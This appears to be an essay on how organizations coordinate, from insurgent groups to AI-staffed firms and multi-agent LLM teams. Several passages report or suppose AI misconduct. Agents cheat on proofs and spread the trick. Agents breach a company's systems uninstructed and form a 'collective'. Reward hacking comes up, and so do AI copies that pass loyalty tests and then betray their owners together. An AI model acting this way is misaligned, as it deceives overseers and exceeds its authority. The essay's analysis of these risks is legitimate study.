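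A movement can consist of several cohesive groups and still be divided. In *Rebel Power* (2017), Peter Krause compared the Palestinian, Zionist, Algerian and Irish national movements and found that they came closest to independence when one group dominated. A dominant group can expect to run the new state, so it has good reason to pursue victory. If two groups are about equally strong, each also has to worry about which will govern, so they may fight each other, or one may sabotage a deal that would put the other in power.

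In Algeria, the National Liberation Front violently crushed its main rival before France left in 1962. This fits Krause's finding, but cause and effect are hard to separate because people often join whichever group already seems to be winning. The finding also rests on only four movements, though it covers many decades. Still, it fits Afghanistan, where the mujahideen parties defeated the government in 1992 and then fought one another for Kabul.

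### Why control is dangerous

Rebel leaders who want control have to give up some secrecy. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes leaders who demand receipts, reports and payrolls even though any of these could help the police find them. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, reported spending more time on accounts than on training. In Belfast in 1973, a Provisional IRA commander required daily reports on planned operations so that his units would not interfere with each other.

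This paperwork is partly a response to the principal-agent problem. Leaders usually want to control how much violence is used and against whom, because too much can turn supporters against them. But they have to recruit people who are willing to be violent, many of whom dislike taking orders. A company can dismiss a disobedient employee or sue a supplier, while a rebel leader has to discipline armed people without the help of courts.

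Even leaders who know what their members are doing may not dare to stop them. David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders tolerated attacks they thought hurt their cause because members would have turned on them otherwise. He claimed the leaders would have stopped fighting well before the 1994 ceasefire if they could have, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

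Shapiro calls this trade-off the terrorist's dilemma. A leader who sends more messages and keeps more records gains control but is easier to find. If he stays silent, his followers may attack the wrong people, steal the group's money or start a fight he wanted to avoid.

The dilemma is severe because one defector can do great harm. A rebel who defects can reveal names and hiding places, whereas a programmer who quits an open-source project does little damage because the project keeps her code. If 100 rebels all know one another, a single informer can betray the other 99. If they work in separate groups of five, and only one member of each group knows an outside contact, an informer can directly betray only four or five people. The police may still trace one group to the next through the contacts, so this arrangement helps only if people learn of an arrest in time to hide. Separate groups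 also find it harder to coordinate attacks or learn from one another's mistakes.

Rebels also try to limit the damage by recruiting people whom a relative or old friend can vouch for, which is one reason the social ties Staniland describes matter so much. Many groups kill suspected informers, some of whom are innocent. Rebel groups can't use the open recruitment that Linux and Wikipedia depend on, because police officers would soon join.

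### Were Iraq's insurgents like open-source developers?

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, dozens of armed groups attacked the occupying troops and later the new government. John Robb, a software executive and former counterterrorism operative in the US Air Force, compared them to open-source developers. In *The Open-Source War* (2005), he pointed out that the American military claimed to kill or capture 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month but estimated that there were only 12,000 to 20,000. At 2,000 a month, the insurgency should have ended in six to ten months. He thought that either the estimate was far too low or the insurgents were a network of small independent groups that could keep recombining after losses.

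Robb argued that such a network was almost immune to the loss of its leaders. He also thought it learned faster than the American military, because new techniques spread quickly from group to group, as the rapid improvement of homemade bombs showed. He thought the Americans had few divisions to exploit, because the groups had put their common goal first and rarely fought each other.

Some evidence at the time supported this view. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), an article on Military.com, described online bulletin boards where fighters shared what they had learned. It cited John Arquilla, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, who said that would-be insurgents in the Sahara had asked for and received advice from Iraq about bombs. Like software, this kind of knowledge can be shared without being given up. Attacks also need almost no integration. Two groups can bomb two convoys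 in the same week without having heard of each other, whereas a Linux patch is useless if it conflicts with the rest of the system.

The largest jihadist group, however, was much more like a company than Robb's comparison implies. According to Shapiro, the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters from 2005 until at least 2010. The group also survived after an American air strike killed its leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006. Its survival doesn't tell us which kind of organization it was. Robb could count it as evidence that such groups don't depend on their leaders, but an organization with deputies and good records can also replace its leader.

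Robb's claim about divisions soon proved wrong. In 2006 many people in Anbar Province turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, partly because it used violence against anyone who disagreed with it. Tribal leaders and former insurgents began to work with the Americans, who eventually paid around 100,000 local fighters, most of them Sunni Arabs like the insurgents. Robb was more accurate about the remedy. He had suggested using militias against the insurgents, though he meant Shiite and Kurdish militias and warned that they would take a horrible toll on Iraq.

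His comparison therefore works better for how techniques spread than for how the groups were organized or held together. Developers who quarrel can each take a copy of the code and carry on, but insurgents couldn't do the same with the towns they were fighting over.

### An American command copies its enemy

General Stanley McChrystal led the United States' most secretive special-operations units from 2003 to 2008. In his book *Team of Teams* (2015), he recalls that his soldiers were far better trained and equipped than al-Qaeda in Iraq but were too slow. After raiding a house, they sent the documents and computers they found to analysts at other agencies, who might take weeks to examine them. By then, the people named had moved.

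McChrystal kept the chain of command but changed how information and decisions moved through it. He put analysts from the intelligence agencies alongside the soldiers and sent some of his best officers to work at those agencies. Every day he held a video conference about current operations, which thousands of people eventually joined. He also let more junior officers approve raids, since they now knew enough about the wider campaign to decide themselves. An evening raid could then provide the target for another the same night.

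McChrystal says his forces carried out 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and about 300 a month two years later. He credits the reorganization for most of the increase, because the number of people hardly grew. But he is citing his own figures in support of his own reforms, and his forces also gained more surveillance aircraft in those years. The number of raids also doesn't show how many targeted the right house.

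His command remained a unified organization. He needed other agencies' agreement to put their liaisons in the same room as his soldiers, but he could order his own units to share what they knew, move officers between them, and take back any authority he had delegated. None of Iraq's insurgents had that power over all the others. It may be easier for a unified organization to delegate decisions than for a dispersed group to create a command that its members will obey.

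Even so, civilian deaths in Iraq rose as the faster raids multiplied. Iraq Body Count, a project that records deaths from press and official reports, counted about 12,000 civilians killed in 2004 and more than 29,000 in 2006. Violence fell sharply only after 2007. By then, the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops, former insurgents had changed sides, and the largest Shiite militia had declared a ceasefire. The raids probably helped by weakening al-Qaeda in Iraq, but nobody can say with much confidence how much of the decline they caused.

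Al-Qaeda in Iraq was close to achieving major political and territorial goals in 2005–2006 but had lost most of its gains by 2008, according to Aronson and colleagues. It recovered in 2012–2013 and renamed itself the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria (ISIS). By then, American troops had left Iraq, the government in Baghdad had alienated many Sunni Arabs, and the civil war in Syria had allowed the group to hold territory that its enemies could hardly reach.

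In August 2013, Shapiro predicted that terrorist groups would never be more than a tolerable nuisance as long as intelligence and police agencies stayed vigilant, because red tape would doom them. Ten months later, ISIS captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. In the areas it held, ISIS kept records with much less fear of a police raid and used them to collect taxes and pay salaries. But holding cities gave its enemies fixed targets, and by 2019 a coalition of states and local forces had retaken all of its territory in Iraq and Syria.

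## What an organization staffed by AI could do that a human one cannot

An organization might escape many of the limits of human staff if its workers were software that it could copy. Rebel leaders can't fully trust their members, so they keep payroll records that could get them arrested, and companies employ supervisors and auditors for much the same reason. People also take years to train and can pay attention to only a few things at once.

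### Copies with the same aims

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is willing to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. The sacrifice would mostly be routine deletion. An organization could save a worker's state when she is rested and concentrating, start a copy from it whenever a short task comes in, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The organization could also teach thousands of copies the same subject in different ways and make its next workers from those that learned best.

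It could select for loyalty in a similar way, by giving copies psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software. Every new copy of a trustworthy version would start with the same motives. Experience might later change those motives, so the organization would replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the saved state. Shulman thought a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. The government could use these copies to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

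Such a group could also bear losses that people would not. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Human attackers would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could restore once it had rebuilt its computers. It would not feel the war-weariness that Mack says makes strong states give up.

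Today's AI models are trained on data rather than copied from a brain, but they have the two properties that Shulman's argument most depends on. An owner can run many identical copies of a model and start each one from the same saved state.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. For example, two copies that both want to fix a program may waste time on the same fault. Hanson also suggested that agreement is hard to maintain on a large scale, because families and small teams usually share values more closely than nations do. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

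Hanson also thought that constant resets would slow innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and it may be hard to combine what they have learned in one mind. An organization that keeps only the best all-rounder may get a worker who is worse at each task than a specialist.

Hanson expected ordinary contracts and property rights to provide most of the benefits Shulman described. An emulation could agree, before it is copied, that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer time. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other emulations, so applying the same rules among copies of one emulation would take little extra effort. He conceded that workers trained for the same range of tasks would probably be copies of one emulation and so would coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason to expect much more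 coordination on larger scales.

His evidence from families and nations is weaker than it looks, because neither can reset its members to an earlier state. His point about values and coordination is stronger, because people who agree about everything still have to find out what the others are doing.

### One leader in every job

Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagined companies in which descendants of today's language models do all the work and management, but he was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such companies would work.

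The first advantage Patel describes is that a company can spread the cost of training an AI over all the copies it makes. If training an AI to design computer chips costs $50 million, the cost per copy is $50,000 for a thousand copies and $50 for a million. A company could therefore give its AI workers far more expertise than it could afford to give individual people. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

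Supervision would change even more. Google has about 30,000 middle managers, according to Patel, who suggests that copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace them all. The copies could plan every product, check every change to the code and answer every customer's message. A central version, "mega-Sundar", would absorb what they learned. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it alone, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

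A human chief executive can't read everything that a large company's managers write. For example, if 30,000 managers each wrote a 1,000-word report every day, they would produce 30 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading all the reports would take 250 people working full time, and each would know only what was in their own share. A company with enough computing power could have AI read everything, though it would still have to work out which reports matter.

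Merging the copies' knowledge, if it works, would answer Hanson's objection about innovation, but it would also weaken Shulman's protection against changing values. A company that resets its workers every evening keeps their motives stable but loses whatever they learned that day. If it merges their experience into a central mind, it may also merge changes in their motives. The company would need a way to keep the knowledge without those changes, and Patel doesn't describe one.

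He also argues that AI companies would evolve faster than human ones. A successful company today can't make an exact copy of itself, because its methods depend on particular people. An AI company could copy its staff, habits and knowledge together, and investors could put more money into the versions that did best.

Even so, Patel does not think one company must take over the whole economy. A company's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside check on them. The larger the company, the more of its activity happens without that check.

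### When headquarters should own everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a formal model to work out when central ownership is more efficient. In the simplest version, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three decide how much effort to put into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then negotiate how to divide the proceeds, and each one's share depends partly on what they could produce without the others. A manager who owns his café can keep running it if negotiations fail, which gives him more reason to make the effort.

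Two numbers describe the trade-off:

- The coordination multiplier λ shows how many times more an extra bit of effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy α is the share of that effort's value, with headquarters and one café, that a manager could produce with his café alone. It lies between 0 and 1.

The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the business. There are six such orders. A manager joins before headquarters in three of them, and in those he adds only what he can produce alone. He joins after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and last in the other two.

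Let v be the value of his extra effort when he works with headquarters and one café. The reward he gets from joining last is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If he owns his café, the rest of his reward is v/6 + αv/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, he can produce nothing alone, but he and headquarters can use both cafés together, so the rest of his reward is λv/6. Central ownership therefore gives him more reason to work if

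λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition guarantees that central ownership is more efficient. For example, if a manager could produce half as much on his own, α is 0.5 and λ must be above 2.5. Central ownership may still be more efficient when λ is lower, especially if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort.

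But if only the local manager has the knowledge needed to run his café, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café while that café's manager is absent, however large λ is. Central ownership then only takes away the managers' fallback, so the managers should own their cafés. This is Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", applied to ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say AI can make such knowledge transferable in three ways. It can turn paper records into searchable data. It can pick up skills that experts can't explain, for instance from transcripts of their conversations or recordings of where they look. And it can find patterns no person would notice, as fraud-detection programs do. If headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge along with his café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

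Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, did part of this in the 1980s with much simpler software. Its headquarters used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples, and the managers' job was to carry out the plan.

Headquarters also has to process all this information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and let K be the number of their businesses that headquarters can process. Only those K benefit from coordination. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

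λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.5, the second factor is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61.

| Businesses headquarters can process (K), out of 10 | λ above which central ownership is certain to be better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1.61 |

Doubling the capacity of headquarters from five businesses to ten halves the coordination gain it needs, even though the managers know no more than before. AI raises this capacity, K, because it can read long documents quickly and search large collections for relevant facts.

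Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for several exceptions. People still handle many objects, read faces and cope with rare cases better than machines do. A controller on Earth can't steer a vehicle on Mars around a rock in time, because signals take minutes to arrive, and a combat drone may need to react within milliseconds. Laws can block mergers, restrict the pooling of data or require a licensed doctor, and people may want a human judge. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. The two economists expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. They also note that headquarters' knowledge may become easier to pass to local managers, which can make decentralization possible where it wasn't before.

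Nobody has measured λ or α for a typical company, so the model gives the direction of AI's effect but not its size. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite American retailing as evidence that centralization is already under way, since the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise came before modern AI, and it has other possible causes, such as buyouts by investment firms.

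The model may even understate the advantage of central ownership in an AI-staffed organization. Managers should own their cafés partly because owners work harder, but an AI manager may work hard without any incentive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more cautious. They think AI agents in different places may still need authority of their own, because no contract can cover everything that might happen.

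### How large an AI-staffed company would grow

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that discussions of AI often treat as one. Competence is how well workers do their tasks. Coordination is how well they work together as their number grows. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, use an example in which a company with m workers produces the following amount per worker:

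L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

Here L is the company's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The middle factor represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly at first and then level off. The last factor combines what workers gain from their colleagues' output with what they lose because they must pay attention to more people. If y is below 1, the losses eventually win, and output per worker is highest when the company has

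1.75/(1 − y) − 1

workers.

| Average coordination (y) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

The same small improvement matters much more near the threshold. Raising y from 0.75 to 0.79 adds about one worker to the best size, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 140.

Competence does not appear in the formula for the best size, because it multiplies output per worker by the same factor whatever the size of the company. A company with L = 5 and y = 0.75 produces 13.8 units per worker with six workers and 13.2 with twelve. If everyone becomes twice as competent, the figures rise to 27.6 and 26.5, and the smaller company still produces more per worker. AI that is far better than people at individual tasks but no better at working together would therefore not change the best size.

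Human teams can also beat a more competent AI, because people have different strengths. Suppose good software needs both coding and writing, and coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers score the reverse. In the model, competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5.

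An AI that scores 3 on both skills would beat each of these people in an individual test. But six copies of it together still have a competence of only 3, because they share the same weaknesses. If the copies coordinate as well as people do, they produce about 8.3 units each, compared with 13.8 for each member of the human team. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of mixed teams "mosaic intelligence".

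The copies may still outcompete human teams if they are cheap enough. Even where the human teams in the example keep their jobs, competition from AI cuts the specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90. An owner could also assemble a team from several different AI systems, which the main model leaves out because it has only one kind of machine.

When y is above 1, a larger company always produces more per worker, and a very large company's output grows roughly in proportion to m^y. If y is 1.25, producing ten times the output takes only 10^(1/1.25), or about 6.3, times as many AI copies. Ten separate companies of the original size would need ten times as many, so a single company can undercut them all. In the model, one giant AI company supplies almost all of any large enough market. In small markets it can't sell enough to benefit fully from its size, and human teams may survive. If coordination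 keeps improving, the AI company eventually needs fewer copies because demand stops growing before its capacity does.

There are good reasons to think AI copies could cross this threshold when people can't. People have limited attention, lose information whenever they explain their work to someone else, and care about their own careers. Copies of one model share the same trained parameters, can hand over all their working files, and may have a common goal. But Imas and colleagues judge that groups of AI agents are still well below the threshold, and whether they will cross it is an empirical question that can't be answered from the model.

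The paper repeatedly stresses that these are results from a model, not forecasts. It uses the formula partly to get concrete numbers, and it says that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limits on capacity would probably stop one company from growing indefinitely.

Whether dispersed groups can keep up depends largely on which AI ability improves first. If AI mainly gets better at individual tasks, small teams with access to it can stay competitive with large companies. In early evidence that fits this, a study cited by Imas and colleagues found that startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. If AI instead gets much better at coordinating with its own copies, equal access to a good AI assistant will not be enough to match an organization that runs a million copies.

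### Whether copies keep the same aims

Shulman, Patel, and Imas and colleagues all expect copies of one AI to have much the same aims. The copies probably do at the start, but two copies with the same aim can still conflict. If a company tells every copy to maximize its own department's budget, the copies will compete with each other.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish two reasons why copies of an AI might cooperate. A copy may care about the others for their own sake, and if so it should keep helping them even when it loses by doing so. Or it may help them only because they share its goals, and should then stop once their interests diverge. An owner can't tell which kind of AI it has by watching the copies work together while their interests agree, because both kinds then behave identically.

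To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder put AI models in a simulated economy. Each instance pays 10 credits a round for its computing power and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between assignments that earn different amounts for itself and for another instance. The researchers can vary what it knows about the other instance and whether the other will learn of its choice. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that describing the task or the model's role differently could change its behaviour dramatically. An organization that gives its copies different jobs may therefore unintentionally give them different loyalties.

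In a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026, agents working on the same task split into opposing camps. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, researchers asked 100 agents to solve mathematical problems and let them exchange messages. Within an hour, some had found a way to cheat, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents then checked the false proofs, warned their colleagues, organized boycotts and filed complaints. Nobody had instructed either side to act this way. The split helped the researchers because the honest agents exposed the cheating, but a company that expected its agents to act as one would have faced an internal dispute.

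An owner might prefer copies that always act together, but this also has a drawback. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages whose members can either stay aligned with humans or direct themselves. Alignment slows a lineage's growth in normal times but helps it in a crisis. If members act separately, the lineage may grow fastest with a mix of both kinds, just as an investor may do best with both shares and bonds. If they must all act alike, the lineage can't hedge, and evolution favours either full alignment or none.

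### The staff and the owners

Copies that stay united may still turn against their owners. Suppose an organization has 1,000 human employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of betraying it. It should expect about ten traitors and will almost certainly have at least one, but the other 990 or so can stop them. Now suppose it has 1,000 copies of one AI, and there is a 1% chance that the AI is disloyal. The expected number of traitors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

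The copies are better at keeping secrets, since a single traitor can reveal a human organization's plan. But if the copies do betray the organization, they are far more dangerous, because they turn together and no loyal colleagues remain to notice or resist. Shulman's tests would lower the 1% chance of betrayal, but an AI that can tell a test from real work might pass and behave differently later.

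The owners may also know little about what the company is doing. Patel claims that AI companies would have no principal-agent problem, but in a footnote to his Dwarkesh Podcast essay he makes an exception for shareholders. The AI staff would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Managers and workers would no longer have conflicting aims, but the knowledge gap between staff and owners would widen.

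AI staff could cause trouble without plotting to. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* describes a Google DeepMind paper on delegation, which argues that the principal-agent problem in AI appears less as deliberate deception than as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to satisfy the letter of its instructions. A human supervisor can also reliably monitor only a limited number of agents.

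In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, they formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, called themselves a "collective", and in some cases made sacrifices for the group. OpenAI had already begun training some of its models to work together, but here the agents cooperated well on something OpenAI had not asked for. Perrault and Wilder caution that the public evidence doesn't show whether the agents cared about one another or only had the same goal.

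An owner could reduce the danger by staffing the organization with several different AIs that check one another. With four AIs, 250 copies of each and the same 1% risk, the chance that at least one AI is disloyal rises to about 4%, but the chance that all four are disloyal falls to one in 100 million. That last figure is correct only if the risks are independent, which is optimistic for models trained on similar data by similar methods. The four AIs would also have different parameters and might have different aims, so the owner would lose some of the advantage that identical copies have over people in coordinating their work.

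## How well groups of AI agents coordinate today

In many experiments, a team of AI agents does no better than a single agent, and sometimes it does much worse, although copies of one AI model should in theory coordinate better than people do. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and using each result to choose the next step.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven open-source systems. The teams failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the system. The paper identifies 14 kinds of failure, including disobeying instructions, repeating steps, losing track of the conversation, ignoring another agent's message and guessing when the agent should have asked. Often no agent checked the result properly.

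These failure rates don't show how much harm poor coordination does, because one agent working alone might have failed at many of the same tasks, for example by forgetting its instructions. And most of the teams used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much better models have since replaced.

Discussion between agents can make their answers worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs on medical questions, coding, finance and other subjects. More of these failures came from teams being unable to correct mistakes or reach a sound decision than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents first saw each other's answers, and some groups suppressed a minority that was right. The study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion helps.

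Agreement between copies of an agent can be worth little. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the owner has paid for three agents instead of one. Agents that start with independent errors can also end up no more accurate than one agent if they talk each other into a single answer.

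### When extra agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of up to four agents with a single agent on an equal computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a manager agent that divided up the work and combined the results, and in some of these the agents could also talk to one another directly. In other teams, the agents debated as equals, or worked separately while a program joined their answers.

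| Task | One agent's success rate | Team with a manager | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Running a computer by text commands | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

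Teams of equals did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information and 5.6% better at office work. Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts can be done separately. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third studies its operations, and the manager only has to combine their findings at the end. A single agent can make an object in Minecraft in about three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and making the object. The teams split this work among several agents. One researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, so they used much of their budget on messages before the third agent did the only necessary work.

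Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the overhead from messages stays the same. This is only a rough guide, as the small gain in office work shows. Their full formula explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, but it correctly predicts the best team structure in 87% of such cases.

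Imas and colleagues cite the study's estimate that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a manager. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. Teams whose agents worked separately failed at 63% of tasks, roughly 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed at about 53%.

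The experiment used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have superseded all nine, but Kim and colleagues report that the same team structures worked best with newer models they had not used to build the formula. The experiment also tested each combination on only 20 problems for the software and text-command tasks.

An equal budget is a fair way to test coordination, but a rich owner can spend more. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to match a single agent's performance, and some owners may pay that to get an answer sooner. But they could also use the extra computing power to let one agent think for longer. According to research by Toby Ord and others, cited by Imas and colleagues, adding agents brings only about half as much improvement as extending a single agent's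 reasoning.

### A manager or a fixed order

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested much larger teams, with 4 to 256 agents, and concluded that capable agents work best when nobody assigns their roles. She tried eight ways of organizing them and reported detailed results for four. Another AI model scored the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| How the agents organized the work | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
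|---|---|---|
| One agent assigned roles to all the others | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents took turns, saw all earlier work and chose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Agents announced their plans, then all acted at once | 0.510 | not reported |
| Agents all chose at once, knowing only roles from past tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The method that worked best is looser than a hierarchy, but someone still has to set the order. It resembles how people write Wikipedia, where each editor reads what others have written and decides what to add. The agents with the most freedom did worst because they couldn't see what the others were doing and often took the same role.

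Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from the freedom to organize themselves. When agents had this freedom and no fixed order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher than with assigned roles, while the weaker GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. But GLM-5 did 12% better taking turns than under a coordinator. Weaker models may therefore need a clear procedure more than a coordinator.

On simple tasks, groups of 64 agents scored 0.964 and groups of 256 scored 0.967, at 4.6 times the cost. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups chose to do nothing. Adding agents did not lower the scores, but this test could not show whether a larger group can achieve more, because the scores were already close to the maximum.

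Dochkina also invented the tasks. The experiment compared teams only with other teams, so a single agent might have done just as well. No people checked the AI judges' scores, and such judges may rate longer answers more highly.

The managers in the two studies had different jobs, which may explain why Dochkina's results seem to contradict the success of managers in financial analysis. Dochkina's coordinator made a plan at the start, and the other agents carried it out without seeing each other's work. The manager in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could work with its team over several rounds and check the team's findings.

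The tasks also differed. A manager can have one agent read a company's filings while another reads the news, because neither needs the other's findings until the end. Dochkina's harder tasks included planning a company's computer security changes in several phases, where later decisions depend on earlier ones. An agent that can read the finished parts can make its own part fit. Each step in Minecraft also depends on the last, but the job is so short that handing it over takes more effort than finishing it. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study used the other's tasks.

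*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) also supports letting agents work from a shared record. Liu compared seven forms of organization on 8,000 invented tasks. Agents with a shared memory and a system that changed its structure to suit the task both did better than a single agent, while hierarchies, committees and chains of specialists did worse. But this was a simulation in which formulas, not AI models, produced the results. The formulas penalized passing information between agents, so organizations that did this repeatedly were bound to score lower.

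Liu then ran a small test with real models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 12 runs of each setup on commercial models, agents with a shared memory scored 94 for quality and single agents scored 92. For efficiency, which takes costs into account, single agents scored 81 and agents with a shared memory scored 45.

### Why checking matters

Small losses add up when work passes through many agents. Suppose ten agents work on a task one after another, and each has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next one needs. The chance that nothing goes missing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker finds and repairs four out of five losses, each step becomes 99% reliable, and the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

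*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working system with this kind of check. One agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third, which can't see the sources, judges whether the argument makes sense. In 474 small projects, the second agent judged that 52% of the drafts it reviewed contained fabrications. The system completed 69% of the projects. The successful ones took 4.3 rounds of revision on average and cost $0.29 each.

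At that price an owner can afford to check everything. The owner still needs auditors, even though no agent had a career or salary that gave it a reason to lie. Waites did not run a controlled comparison. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, so the checker may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself. The system also drafted the paper about its own performance, under Waites's direction.

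### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents have done much better on some real projects. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how AI agents had rewritten it from the programming language Zig into Rust. One engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows (planned series of steps for agents to carry out), which ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

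That is almost 49,000 lines a day. At two seconds a line, the engineer would have needed 27 hours a day to read them, so most of the checking must have been automatic. A port is unusually easy to divide up and to check automatically. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and agents can translate many files separately. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistake. Programmers can also run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.

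A port therefore meets Benkler's conditions for peer production almost perfectly, because the work is modular and the parts are easy to check and combine. The Bun port also builds on years of human decisions about what Bun should do, much as Grokipedia built on Wikipedia's text. Agents that had to design a new program would have no finished version to compare it with. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the new code will be easy to maintain.

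The details come from Sumner himself, and Anthropic, which sells AI coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the port as an example of work that almost anyone might eventually be able to order for a few dollars if computing keeps getting cheaper. If that happens, large organizations won't be the only ones with this ability.

Anthropic's figures on its own agents are also self-reported. In September 2026 the company said that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The figures measure how much responsibility Claude has, not how well many copies of it work together.

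According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by the most advanced models to agents working together, and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for longer. He and his colleagues have found that agents trained in groups easily settle into working alone instead of dividing up the task.

### Coordination that the owner did not want

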